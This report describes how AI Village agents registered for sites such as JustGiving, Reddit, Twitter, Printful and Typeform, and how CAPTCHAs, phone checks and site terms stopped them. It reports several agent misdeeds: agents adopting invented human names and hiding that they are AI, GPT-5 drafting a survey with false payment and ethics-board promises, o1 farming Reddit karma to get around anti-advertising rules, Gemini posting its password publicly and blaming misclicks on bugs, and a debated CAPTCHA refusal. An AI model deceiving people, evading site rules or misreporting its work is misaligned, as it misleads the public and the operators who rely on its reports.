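# Account creation and service sign-ups by the AI Village and other browser-using AI agents

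## How the AI Village agents work and what a website asks of a new user

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser and a command line, that let it take actions. Agents working on the open internet soon need accounts, because many sites let anyone read but only let registered users post, sell or collect money. Many sites also try to tell people from programs during registration. Much of the public evidence on how agents handle registration comes from the AI Village, an experiment that the non-profit Sage runs through its AI Digest project. In the Village, frontier models (the most capable ones from the leading AI companies) each have a computer and pursue goals together while anyone can watch.

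The idea for the AI Village came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did, as Shoshannah Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*. AI Digest began with four agents, which Adam Binksmith presented in *Introducing the AI Village* in April 2025. They ran for about two hours a day, and their goal was to raise as much money for charity as they could. A year later, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

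AI Digest operates these agents and sets their goal and rules. Its staff usually post a new goal in the group chat on a Monday, repeat it in each model's standing instructions, and then send perhaps one to four more messages during the week. An agent that comes across a registration form midweek therefore usually has to decide for itself whether to fill it in.

### From prompt to click

The agents work from screenshots, not a live view of the screen. Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, published in June 2026, describes a cycle that starts with a prompt containing a description of the agent's situation and tools, its own memory notes, the latest chat messages, and its recent actions with its reasoning at the time. The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, for example to click at given coordinates, type some text or send a chat message. The Village server carries out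 the instruction on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt. A form with three fields and a button can take seven turns even when nothing goes wrong: a click and some typing for each field, then a click on the button.

This makes the agents slow and sometimes inaccurate. In a staff message on AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), Binksmith warned the agents off games that need quick reactions, since they can act only once every few seconds. A puzzle with a short time limit would be hard for the same reason. Clicking is also difficult because the model has to specify the right spot on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, blamed software bugs for its troubles in a 2025 contest to run merchandise shops. According to staff notes added to its own account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, most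 of these were caused by misclicks and wrongly filled fields. A check is therefore not always the reason a registration fails. In the same contest, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, spent more than 75 minutes trying to create a shop before a viewer pointed out that the shop's name was too long.

One agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, cannot process images, so staff gave it only a command line and a script for reading its email. It sometimes asks other agents to do visual tasks.

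Agents need memory as much as they need the ability to click. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after every 40 actions the system prompts the agent to write down what to keep. The agent adds this to its earlier notes and starts a new session with all of them in view. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, but a username or password saved in April is useful in June only if the agent kept it in every rewrite. Agents can also query a search tool that covers the Village's past chat, but they have to know that something is missing. Binksmith reports that an agent will sometimes leave its Twitter account out of its notes and never tweet again.

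Notes can also preserve a mistake. Kozobarich observes that when notes are shortened, they keep the conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors during the shop contest and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a system fault. During a sign-up, an agent could note "this site is broken" after one bad click and not go back.

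### The accounts an agent starts with

Each new agent receives a Linux computer on which it may install anything, a Google Workspace account (Google's package for organisations, with Gmail and shared documents) and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Staff add the GitHub account to a Village group. The agents use the group's access token for Cloudflare, a web company, to put websites online without each registering with a host.

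The Google account shortens later sign-ups the most. Many sites offer a "Sign in with Google" button beside their own form. When a user presses it, the site sends the browser to Google, which confirms that the user has a Google account and passes on a name and email address. The site can then open an account without a new password, and often without sending a code, because Google has already verified the address. An agent whose browser is logged in to Google may need three or four clicks. According to Binksmith, some agents have used the button to join Twitter, the newsletter service Substack and Printful, a company that prints and ships merchandise to order.

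Staff have in effect already done the hardest registration, the Google account. Google sometimes requires a text message or phone call before a person can create an account or sign in to one, and an agent without a phone could fail there, before it had an email address to give other sites. Later accounts rely on the credibility of that first one, so a quick Substack sign-up doesn't prove that an agent could establish itself online from nothing.

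The supplied accounts do not cover everything. At the start of the shop contest, staff also gave the agents Binksmith's details for verification steps that needed a human.

### The steps of an ordinary registration

A site may turn a visitor away before showing any form. It can often tell whether the internet address a visitor connects from belongs to a home, a phone company or a data centre. Abusive programs often run on rented servers, so some sites refuse data-centre addresses or put extra tests in front of them, whoever is using them. The Village agents are probably exposed to such blocks. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the full export of the project's records, refers to the agents' machines as "droplets", the hosting company DigitalOcean's word for the virtual servers it rents out.

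The new user then fills in the form with a name, an email address and a password. None of this is a test, and neither is the box that users usually tick at this point to accept the site's terms of service.

Many forms include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or checkbox meant to admit people and stop programs. A puzzle tests a skill that programs are supposed to lack, such as picking an object out of a cluttered picture. A bare checkbox relies more on signs of automation in the browser and in the way the pointer moves. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes how, in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 got stuck in an endless series of "claw machine" puzzles, looking for a toy airplane, while two Claude agents got viewers to solve theirs. When a viewer solves the CAPTCHA, the site has detected a real person, but that person will not be using the account. Agents may also decline to try. Tekofsky notes that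 in spring 2025 the Claude agents refused to tick a box marked "I am not a robot". A later section covers how well CAPTCHAs stop newer agents.

The site may then send a code or link to the address on the form. This tests whether the new user controls the mailbox, and it requires another address for each extra account. A Village agent with Gmail can pass this check much as a person would, if the message arrives. During a chess tournament in December 2025, recorded on AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, Binksmith solved GPT-5's CAPTCHAs on Lichess, but the emailed login links never came and GPT-5 played no games. Some sites skip the email check. Claude Opus 4 discovered during the shop contest that the publishing site Telegraph didn't require one, and published more than 25 promotional articles there.

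A phone number is harder to supply than an email address because numbers are scarcer. Google says its phone check is meant to prove that the user is not a robot, and it also limits how many accounts each number can create. The phone need not belong to the account holder, since Google suggests that people whose number it rejects use a relative's or friend's. The Village does not supply its agents with phones, so an agent at this step needs somebody to lend it a number. Tekofsky lists a phone and a budget among the resources that o3 wrongly believed it had.

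Other checks apply only after the account exists. A site or one of its communities may not let a user post until the account has reached a certain age or earned enough approval from other users. The discussion site Reddit measures this approval in points called karma, and many communities there set a minimum. An agent cannot meet such requirements in an afternoon, so it may complete the sign-up form and still be unable to do what it registered for.

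Sites that handle money tend to also require a bank card or an identity document, to make sure there is a legal person who can pay and be held responsible for fraud. An AI agent is not a legal person, and in August 2025 Binksmith reminded the Village agents that they had no money. Even if an agent fills in the form, the account has to use a human's card or identity document.

### Three sources of authority

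An agent that passes the checks is able to register, but it may not be authorised to. In this report, a sign-up is authorised if the operator's goal covers it and it follows both the operator's rules and the site's rules. The goal is the task the operator has set, and it covers any sign-up that the task names or plainly needs. For example, a contest to run a merchandise shop implies an account with a company that makes merchandise. The operator's rules apply whatever the goal. One rule from the Village's later period requires agents to get staff approval before they contact strangers or post on sites meant for people. The site's rules are the terms every user accepts at registration, which may bar automated accounts, false names or more than one account per person.

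The goal, a site's terms and the operator's rules can conflict. In an invented example, the agents' goal is to find players for a word game they have built. One agent finds a forum for puzzle fans whose terms allow automated accounts if they are labeled, and it adds the label. The last page of the registration form requires a short introduction, which the forum publishes to all its members. The agent writes two lines about the game and submits the form without asking anyone. The goal covers this account and the forum's terms allow it, but the operator's rules do not, because the introduction is a post on a site meant for people and the agent had no approval for it.

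The chess tournament brought the agents into conflict with a site's rules. When they went to Lichess to register, they found that it forbids computer-assisted players. Binksmith told them to go ahead as long as they played only each other. This made the operator's wishes clear but could not change Lichess's terms, even though games among agents may have been harmless to other players.

Some models also report internal restrictions on creating accounts. During a break between goals in August 2025, Binksmith suggested that the agents explore Twitter. According to AI Digest's *Holiday* page for that week, o3 completed an email check and Cloudflare's anti-bot tests to open an account, while Claude Opus 4 reported "an internal restriction preventing me from creating social media accounts" and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the same obstacle. All three received the same suggestion and faced the same site,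 so the difference probably came from the models' training, or from what each model believed its training forbade.

### How far to trust the record

Most of what outsiders can easily read about the Village is on a timeline with one page per goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries there, and AI Digest marks each one as possibly inaccurate. According to the notes to the AI Digest dataset, the model wrote its summaries without seeing inside the computer sessions, and agents, especially older models, sometimes misreport what happened in theirs. Sign-ups take place inside those sessions, so a summary may repeat an agent's claim that it registered, or that it hit a bug, when the model had no way to check it.

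The shop contest shows how large the errors in the summaries can be. According to its summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product and o3 made no sales. Binksmith checked the Printful accounts, and the results announced on AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) page for July credit Gemini with four orders and o3 with eight. Claude Opus 4 had 24 orders, while the summary gives 40. Staff messages and editors' notes therefore deserve more weight than the summaries, and an agent's own account deserves the least. The dataset, available to researchers on request, would settle many doubtful cases because it holds about 1.14 million computer turns with their screenshots.

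The Village numbers its days from 2 April 2025. According to the dataset's notes, the count skips most weekends, but the timeline's dates fit a count of every calendar day, with 26 June as Day 86 and 3 November as Day 216.

With rare exceptions, the Village runs only one copy of each model. The main exception is a second Claude Opus 4.5, which staff ran in different software for comparison. When one agent gives up on a form and another completes it, the cause may be the model, the notes each agent has accumulated, or something another agent said in the chat. Tekofsky therefore treats events in the Village as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often it does.

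At first anyone watching could write in the group chat, and viewers solved CAPTCHAs, gave advice and played tricks on the agents. The chat closed more than once, so the operator's two accounts of when this ended are compatible. Binksmith gives the open period as April to August 2025, while Tekofsky says staff closed the chat midway through the shop contest, which ran from 26 June to 16 July. A viewer was still advising Claude Opus 4 on 30 June, so the first closure came after that. On 16 July Binksmith announced that the chat was open again for the break after the contest, and told the agents that they need not follow viewers' suggestions. Viewers were still coaching them the next day, and the final closure came between then and the end of August. By 15 August the agents had a new feature for requesting a human helper, who would do a step that they could not do themselves.

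Before July 2025, viewers could therefore watch the agents sign up for accounts and step in at any moment. This applies to every account the agents opened for their first goal, the charity fundraiser.

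## The 2025 charity fundraiser and its Twitter, JustGiving and Reddit accounts

The fundraiser ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025. According to AI Digest, the agents' goal was to choose a charity together and "raise as much money as you can for it". The first four agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI.

The goal didn't specify a website. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 podcast interview, Binksmith said that staff messaged the goal to the agents once, at the start, and did not yet repeat it in their standing instructions. The agents had to work out for themselves that they needed a fundraising platform, and then pick one. They had Google accounts but no money or bank account. Staff did not yet require agents to get approval before outreach, so an agent could register wherever it, or a persuasive viewer, thought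 useful.

### Two donation pages

The agents chose Helen Keller International, whose vitamin A programme they estimated saves a life for about $3,500. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then opened a page for it on JustGiving, a site where people collect donations for charities. The page had raised $300 when Binksmith introduced the Village a week after the start. This kind of page suits an agent without a bank account because donations go to the charity without passing through the organiser.

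Some supporters in the European Union could not donate through the first page because of restrictions on cross-border donations, so the agents added a second JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, for a charity that gives children preventive malaria drugs. The page lists the organiser as "Claude Sonnet", which could mean either Claude model, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more likely because it already had a page. The text describes the organisers as a "team of AI agents". JustGiving left the page up and now lists the fundraiser as complete, but it is unknown whether anyone at the company noticed that AI agents were running it.

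JustGiving displays a notice on the agents' fundraising page that the charity, Malaria Consortium, had not consented to the page or reviewed its content. The site lets users raise money for a charity without asking it first, and the agents did so. Their goal didn't require them to ask, but Malaria Consortium had no say in whether software should collect money in its name.

### The "I'm not a robot" box

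Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to set up a JustGiving campaign while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was succeeding at it. Tekofsky attributes this to a weaker model attempting the same things as a stronger one. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a profile that a model wrote from the Village's records, the agent also reached a sign-up checkbox marked "I'm not a robot", which viewers in the chat urged it to click. One told it, "That's your decision 3.5 Sonnet". The agent tried several times, and each time concluded that it could not complete the check.

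In Tekofsky's version, "the upstanding Claudes" refused to tick the box, whereas the profile describes something closer to inability. Neither account quotes the agent's reasons. Chat models often say "I can't" both when they are unable to do something and when they believe they shouldn't, so the two versions may describe the same messages. Tekofsky was on the staff, which supports the refusal version, but the remark is a half-joking example in a list, and the profile has more detail.

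Neither writer explains how Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through. Tekofsky's use of the plural suggests that it also balked at such a box at some point. Perhaps it ticked this one, or a person did, or JustGiving never showed it the check, since many sites test only visitors they find suspicious.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did refuse, the refusal was honest. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, from the web standards body W3C, explains that sites use such tests to check that a user is a human and not a software robot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was software. Because the tests are meant to check for a person, an AI agent filling in a registration form isn't exempt even if it doesn't count as a "bot". Futurism cites a programming forum where most users argued that bots merely execute their programming while an AI makes decisions, which may be a reasonable way to classify programs.

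A better argument for clicking is that the agent is only operating a control, as it does when it presses "Next", and isn't making a statement. This kind of box tests the browser and the pointer for signs of automation, and probably nobody relies on the words beside it. However, models don't always treat the click that way. Futurism describes a screenshot in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a later product, ticks a "Verify you are human" box and explains that the step is "necessary to prove I'm not a bot". An agent that gives this explanation is treating the click as a claim about itself, and the claim is false.

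AI Digest's goal covered a donation page, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its operator's authority to open one. But the test belonged to JustGiving, and AI Digest could not waive it. There is also no record of staff telling the agent to click. The pressure came from viewers, and Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the chat did not mark which participants ran the Village. An agent could only learn from experience that he and his colleague Zak were the people who fixed things.

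The refusal would have been overcautious if the agent had given up on the page while an honest option remained. There was such an option, since a staff member could have opened the page under their own name and let the agent write the text. The agent raised the problem in the chat, where viewers left the decision to it, but the profile doesn't mention it asking staff to take over the form. Its caution did not harm the campaign, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the page running within days.

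### Twitter and the EA Forum

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also opened the Village's Twitter account in the first week. Neither Binksmith nor Tekofsky describes the registration, though the "Sign in with Google" button would have made it short. A viewer suggested a profile picture of four AI agents in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and the agent generated one with ChatGPT. On 14 April the agents answered questions from the public in an "ask me anything" session on Twitter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the account had 177 followers on 23 April.

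According to Tekofsky, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent that kept a working social media campaign going. Its campaign was slow, though. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes it spending three computer sessions planning Twitter updates before it posted any.

The agent also posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar. The agents had chosen their charities on the same principle, so it was a sensible place to ask for donations. No source mentions a check that delayed the agent there. In its notes from mid-April, GPT-4o refers to a forum post listing rewards for donors, such as a social media mention, when the total passed certain amounts.

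Two OpenAI models were less successful with Twitter. One of them, GPT-4.1, replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, took on the job of creating a Twitter account, and then dropped it. Tekofsky lists this among several tasks that it started and abandoned, and gives no cause. There is no evidence that a phone check stopped it. The model also did not always give up when something blocked it. AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* describes it trying one broken document link about 40 times over several days. The team already had a working Twitter account, so a second would have added little.

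The other model, o1, failed to log in to an existing Twitter account. It avoided the Google button, and Twitter showed a screen headed "Suspicious login prevented" and asked for a texted code or a backup code, neither of which o1 had. AI Digest's *o1* quotes the agent's report of this but does not make clear whose account it was. A site can thus ask for a phone long after registration, and an agent that changes how it logs in may trigger the request.

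### o1's plan for Reddit

The agents divided the social media sites among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. The Village's machines could not always reach the site. According to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, the agent GPT-4o tried on several days and was blocked by network security each time. o1 must have got past the block at least sometimes, because it had an account and commented from it. There is no record of how it registered or what Reddit asked for.

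Many Reddit communities set a karma minimum, so o1 planned to earn enough karma by commenting and then post about the fundraiser in relevant communities. The commenting went badly. The agent scrolled through threads looking for comments that were not there, and some of its comments were visible only to itself. Reddit's spam filters can hide a comment from everyone but its writer. But some of the comments may never have gone through, since o1 also had great trouble with ordinary web pages and spent six days failing to send one email with an attachment.

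o1 succeeded on about the fifth attempt. In a thread that compared it favourably with o3-mini, another OpenAI model, it wrote, "I am o1—thank you for the shoutout!" and offered to answer questions. Reddit suspended the account before o1 had enough karma to go further.

The suspension happened between 2 and 16 April, the two weeks that o1 spent in the Village, and probably before the 14th. By about then GPT-4o favoured Twitter in its notes because of "technical issues with Reddit", and o1's last recorded sessions, on 14 and 15 April, were all about email, press contacts and shared files. Tekofsky writes that Reddit suspended o1 "for being a bot" but does not quote Reddit's notice, so the company's own reason is unknown. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), a comparison with the following year's fundraiser, calls it a ban. On Reddit a ban usually means that one community's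 moderators have shut a user out, while a suspension applies to the whole site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also called it an account suspension at the time, and that is probably right.

o1 could have been detected through its data-centre address, its repeated failed comments, or its one successful comment, in which it named itself. If the comment was the cause, o1 lost the account because it was open about what it was. The agents were less open while working on their next goal, a story event in San Francisco. Binksmith recalls that a viewer said venues weren't replying because the emails were signed by Claude, and that the agents then invented human names for themselves. By 21 May GPT-4.1's notes included the instruction "never reference AI or automation in public content".

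The goal covered promotion on Reddit, and the staff do not seem to have objected to it. o1's plan to collect karma first is harder to defend. Communities require a minimum amount of karma partly to keep out people who come only to advertise, and o1 wanted karma so that it could advertise. Even if every comment was polite, the plan would evade the purpose of the rule, as it would if a person did the same.

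After the suspension, Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the Village's help desk about o1's account and the network block. It had to start again a couple of times because it typed into the wrong fields. There is no record of anyone appealing to Reddit. On 16 April staff replaced o1 with its successor, o3, which made images for the campaign instead of taking over the Reddit work.

### What people did for the agents

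There is no report of a person completing a registration for the agents during the fundraiser. People mostly gave advice and access. Staff kept the passwords to the agents' Google accounts because an agent might have revealed one on the live stream, so agents that were logged out had to ask staff to log them back in. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the agents could be inventive about this, sending message after message in the chat, writing to a help-desk address that staff had put in their prompt, and getting other agents to write too.

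Binksmith found that many viewers were glad to do things for the agents because they liked them. Others talked the agents into attempting a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for sexual content, and staff had to moderate the chat earlier than planned. An open-ended goal like raising "as much money as you can" rules out little, and an OnlyFans page could be defended under it. Tekofsky does not report how far the agents got with the page.

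GPT-4o instead tried to set up Phantom, a cryptocurrency wallet, to take donations. It was stuck for days on the screen for choosing a PIN, a form it could not operate rather than a test of whether the user was human. It then switched to another wallet, MetaMask, and reported that it had installed it. Unlike JustGiving, a wallet would have put donors' money directly under the agent's control, so the failure may have been fortunate.

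### The money

The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. JustGiving lists a total of $502.26 for the Malaria Consortium page. The agents had aimed to raise $7,000, split equally between the two charities, because $3,500 was the estimated cost of saving one life.

Most of the money seems to have come between mid-April and 23 April. o1's mid-April notes record $400 in all, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes for 23 April record $1,451 for Helen Keller International alone. If both sets of notes were up to date, the Helen Keller page received only about $30 more in its last two weeks. Donors left comments such as "Good work, agents!", and Tekofsky later identified people watching the Village as the main source of the 2025 donations. These viewers needed only a working donation page, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had provided in the first week. Reddit might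 have reached people who had never heard of the Village, but once o1's account was gone, the agents had few ways to reach them besides Twitter, the EA Forum and emails to the press.

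## Asking people for help with logins, June to September 2025

After the fundraiser, the agents decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in San Francisco. The event involved venues, phone calls and bookings, which are harder to arrange from a browser than a donation page. The agents handled these partly by opening accounts and partly by asking people for help.

### Phone accounts for the June event

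According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wanted to hold the event in a library in Oakland. When the library did not answer their emails, they concluded they had to call, but they could not speak or hear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the staff asking them to call, and ten minutes later a viewer in the chat offered to do it. The same viewer then pointed out that the library took bookings online.

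The agents still wanted to phone other venues and did not know whether anyone would volunteer again, so they tried to open accounts with services that might let them make calls: Zoom, the free calling app TextNow, Google Voice, and Twilio, which sells phone services to software developers. AI Digest does not say which attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to get into TextNow after staff had told the agents to stop looking for venues and use a park, when nobody needed to phone anyone. The goal arguably covered opening a phone account during the venue search, though less clearly if the account was only opened in case it became useful. Once the search had ended, Gemini's attempts were no longer part of the task.

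By this time the agents had opened their own accounts on Twitter, the design site Canva and the shared text editor Etherpad. Some other sites required a phone number or an identity document. o3 tried to make an invitation on Partiful, a site for organising parties, but got no further than a text-message check. Picture CAPTCHAs stopped most of the agents, which AI Digest considers consistent with their generally poor understanding of images. The Claude models also tended to hesitate before declaring themselves "not a robot", as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in April. Viewers coached the agents through some of these checks.

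### A password in a tweet

The event took place on 18 June, and the agents then had a week's holiday. On 23 June Gemini's browser stopped registering clicks and its typing began to lag. By the next day Gemini had also lost access to its Google account. Gemini then found it hard to ask for help, because the staff's help desk was an email address and Gemini's email was in that account.

According to AI Digest, Gemini tweeted a request for support to Google and included its password. Twitter immediately suspended the account. Gemini later explained its reasoning: "by providing the password, I would prove I was the legitimate owner". It also expected Google to see that its login page was wrongly rejecting the password. Gemini called this logic deeply flawed and attributed it to frustration.

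Typing a password into a login form proves ownership because only the owner and the site are supposed to know it. Once the password is in a public tweet, any reader can copy it, so it no longer proves ownership and may give them access to the account.

However, the tweet may not have contained a working password, since staff kept the agents' Google passwords from them. Gemini may have guessed a password, or saved a wrong one in its notes and trusted it. Either would explain why Google rejected it, but AI Digest's summary does not settle this. If the password was wrong, the tweet did less damage, but Gemini's judgement was just as poor, because it believed the password was real.

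Twitter's reason for the suspension is uncertain too. The speed of the suspension suggests an automatic filter, which might have reacted to the password or to something else about the account. Nobody has published Twitter's notice, or Reddit's notice for o1's suspension in April.

Claude Opus 4 sent an urgent email to the help desk, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted on Gemini's behalf. Opus's email was the better response because it used the channel the operator had set up for such problems. Gemini could have asked for that email in the group chat. The chat does not depend on the agent's browser or Google account, and staff and viewers were reading it.

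Gemini then repaired the browser largely on its own. It downloaded the Firefox source code, searched it from the command line, and traced the trouble to the component that draws web pages. Sonnet corrected a mistake in one of Gemini's commands. On 25 June Gemini turned off a graphics setting and the controls worked again. It could not fix the Google login itself, because staff held the password. It had its email back by early July, when it wrote to the help desk about another problem, so someone on staff had presumably logged it in.

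### A park permit and a day's wait

In the same week the agents were planning a second gathering, in Dolores Park on 29 June. For the first one, Binksmith had told them to pick a public park, not to get a permit and to concentrate on finding people to come, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). This time they tried to get a permit, which required a login to ActiveNet, a booking system that city recreation departments use. They did not have the password, so they wrote to the help desk and heard nothing for more than 24 hours.

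It is unclear who set up this ActiveNet account. Staff may have done it, or an agent may have opened it and then lost the password when it shortened its notes. It is also unclear why staff didn't reply. They may not have seen the message in time, or they may still have thought a permit unnecessary, and an agent waiting for an answer cannot tell which.

When no one answered, the agents left the permit alone and voted on ideas for a small web tool. There is no sign that they tried to register again under an invented name, though they had used invented names with venues a few weeks earlier. They lost perhaps one or two sessions to the wait. In its recap, AI Digest mentions an "encore picnic", probably the gathering of 29 June, but doesn't say whether it had a permit.

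### The Printful accounts

For the shop contest, which began on 26 June, the operator had thought about identity checks in advance. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that a seller on Redbubble, a marketplace for printed merchandise, needed a verified PayPal account and a scan of an identity document, and staff lent the agents his details for such steps. All four agents eventually had a Printful account. The two Claude models went straight to Printful. o3 started with Redbubble, ran into CAPTCHAs and did not have a shop running until around 8 July. Gemini 2.5 Pro said Firefox's password manager was blocking the Printful sign-up form, but staff denied this in an editor's note. They dated its first shop to 13 days before the end of the contest. Gemini also emailed the help desk, then ignored the reply. The operator's authority for these accounts was unusually clear, because the goal called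 for a shop and staff supplied a person's details. According to AI Digest's published figures, the four accounts made a combined profit of $255.

### A survey account that nobody could place

By September viewers could no longer write in the chat, so they could not help the agents solve CAPTCHAs. On 8 September staff gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment with human subjects. The six were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

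The agents chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design with three factors, two with three versions and one with two, giving 18 conditions. Each participant would see only one. Opus calculated that the study needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. To run it, the agents needed a survey tool and somewhere to find participants.

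The agents could already make surveys with Google Forms, which came with their Google accounts. Opus made a form, but its teammates got a "page not found" error when they opened the link, and forms by two other agents failed in the same way. The agents blamed a bug in Google Drive. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky thinks the agents most likely cut short or garbled such links when they trimmed their notes. If so, the team signed up for another service because it had lost the correct links to its existing forms.

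The agents moved to Typeform, a commercial survey service, and no sign-up check seems to have delayed them. The free account accepted only 10 responses. Staff were willing to pay for more, but the agents did not know whether the account was o3's or Opus's until they shared screenshots and confirmed it was Opus's. Each agent keeps its own notes, so a whole team can rely on an account that only one member can open, and that member may not have recorded that the account is its own.

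On 15 September Zak, Binksmith's colleague, moved the account to a plan that cost $59 a month and allowed 1,000 responses. This help differed from solving a CAPTCHA because the operator was now paying for a service that an agent had chosen and signed up for.

The agents also promised survey participants confidentiality, although everything in the Village is public. Zak pointed this out the day after the upgrade, and the agents replaced the promise with a warning that anyone could see the responses. GPT-5 had separately built a survey in Tally, another form service, with false promises of payment and an ethics review board. It never showed this version to the other agents or to any participants. Tekofsky writes that staff sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading people. The sign-up checks would not have caught these problems, because they only test who is registering.

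### Six blocked ways to recruit

The agents then had to find participants. AI Digest's summary lists six places where they tried and failed.

Some of the agents' Twitter accounts had been suspended. The summary does not name them, but Tekofsky reports that Gemini could not help with recruitment because Twitter, Reddit and LinkedIn had all banned it. The password tweet therefore probably left the team with one fewer Twitter account for the experiment nearly three months later.

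The agents wanted to post on eight Discord servers, which are separate communities within the chat service, but they could not solve Discord's CAPTCHAs.

Reddit's network security blocked the agents' connection, as it had blocked GPT-4o's in April. Tekofsky describes a ban on Gemini, which is different from a network block. Gemini may have encountered both, or may have reported one as the other. The agents returned to Reddit in October.

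The agents got repeated errors on LinkedIn when they used the "Sign in with Google" button, which had made registering on other sites easy. LinkedIn may have been rejecting an account it had already banned, or the agents may have misclicked.

**Hacker News**, a discussion site popular with programmers, is the best-documented case, and it shows how misleading the list can be. According to the summary, the site required email verification and the message never arrived. Tekofsky adds that o3 filled in the registration form but missed the "I'm not a robot" box, then spent an hour waiting for a confirmation email. The site may never have sent one, because the form was incomplete. When o3 went back and ticked the box, the site gave it an audio challenge, which it failed. AI Digest had noted in June that agents could in theory install speech-to-text software, but there is no sign that o3 tried this.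 Earlier, during the shop contest, Hacker News had locked o3 out with warnings about CAPTCHA abuse, according to AI Digest.

Some **blogs** accepted comments only from registered users, and the agents could not create the accounts. This is the vaguest of the six entries, with no blog named and no check described.

One agent remarked that they could design sophisticated experiments "but cannot click 'I'm not a robot.'" In fact, o3 did click it, then failed the test that followed. The other entries in the list probably also rest on agents' own reports, so some of the blocks may have been partly the agents' mistakes too. The sites still had reason to be wary, because although the goal covered recruiting participants, the agents wanted to join these communities to advertise, as o1 had on Reddit.

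### What the human helpers could do

From August, agents could request a human helper. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz, regular viewers with no role in running the Village, describe the process as they later saw it. An agent filled in a form asking the community for help with an individual task. The form was narrower than the open chat, where viewers also offered ideas and distractions.

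Requests for help achieved little in September. Some timed out because nobody responded. One helper agreed to post the survey on Discord and got it into one server, but then ran into membership restrictions and did not reach the other seven. Gemini waited for human help and eventually turned to writing the final report.

The Discord session suggests that CAPTCHAs were only part of the problem, since the membership restrictions stopped a person too. The agents would have needed a member of each of the eight servers willing to vouch for the survey, and a volunteer picking up a single task was unlikely to be one.

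### Thirty-nine responses

The agents did better with channels they already had. Staff had reminded them that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers. Opus sent personal messages to more than 25 professors at universities including MIT, Stanford and Harvard, but these brought in almost no participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a large email campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. Tekofsky credits Sonnet's emails and tweet with bringing in the participants. The tweet probably brought in more of them, since most of the emails could not have reached anyone. Many of the respondents were men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees, which would also fit an audience that follows AI experiments on Twitter.

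The survey closed with 39 responses, under a third of the 126 it needed. Without Zak's upgrade to the paid plan, it would have stopped at 10. More accounts might have brought in more people, so the failed sign-ups may have limited the study.

The survey asked participants for the last digit of their birth year, which the agents meant to use to assign each person at random to one of the 18 conditions, but they never built the step that did this. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini had tested the survey on themselves without noticing. Opus discovered the omission on 19 September, when it exported the data and found no conditions in it. The agents therefore had nothing to compare, and collecting all 126 responses would not have changed that.

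## A throwaway Reddit account and a blog-comment campaign, October and November 2025

On 20 October 2025, a month after the experiment ended, Binksmith gave the agents a broader goal, "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". He later extended the work to a second week. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents decided to build a benefits screener, a web page where visitors describe their circumstances and see public programmes that might pay them. It covered 12 programmes, including food assistance in the United States, health insurance in India and cash transfers in Brazil. They then had to put the page online and find people to use it, and both steps led them to sign-up forms.

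### The Static.app suspension

The agents tried four publishing services on 23 October, so they do not seem to have had the shared Cloudflare token yet. o3 started with localtunnel, a tool that gives a program on one computer a temporary public address. The address worked for o3 but not for the other agents, because it admitted only visitors from approved internet addresses. The agents then tried Surge, a hosting service, which accepted their files but showed "not found" pages instead.

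Next they opened an account at Static.app, another host, which suspended it immediately. They ended the day on Netlify Drop, where a user publishes a site by dragging a folder onto a page. They found that it put a password on new sites by default. At 1:57 p.m. Pacific time, three minutes before the Village closed for the day, they sent the help desk an urgent email.

AI Digest mentions the suspension only briefly, without naming the agent that registered or quoting a notice from Static.app. The company evidently let the agent register and then closed the account, quickly enough to suggest an automatic filter. Free hosts attract phishing pages, which imitate companies to collect personal details, so many hosts screen new accounts. A benefits screener presumably asks about income and family, and a filter might have mistaken it for phishing. Another possible cause is the agents' data-centre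 IP address.

There is no sign that the agents asked Static.app for an explanation. The suspension did little harm, since o3 had a version of the site working through Netlify Drop the next day, though its link to the document about Brazil was broken.
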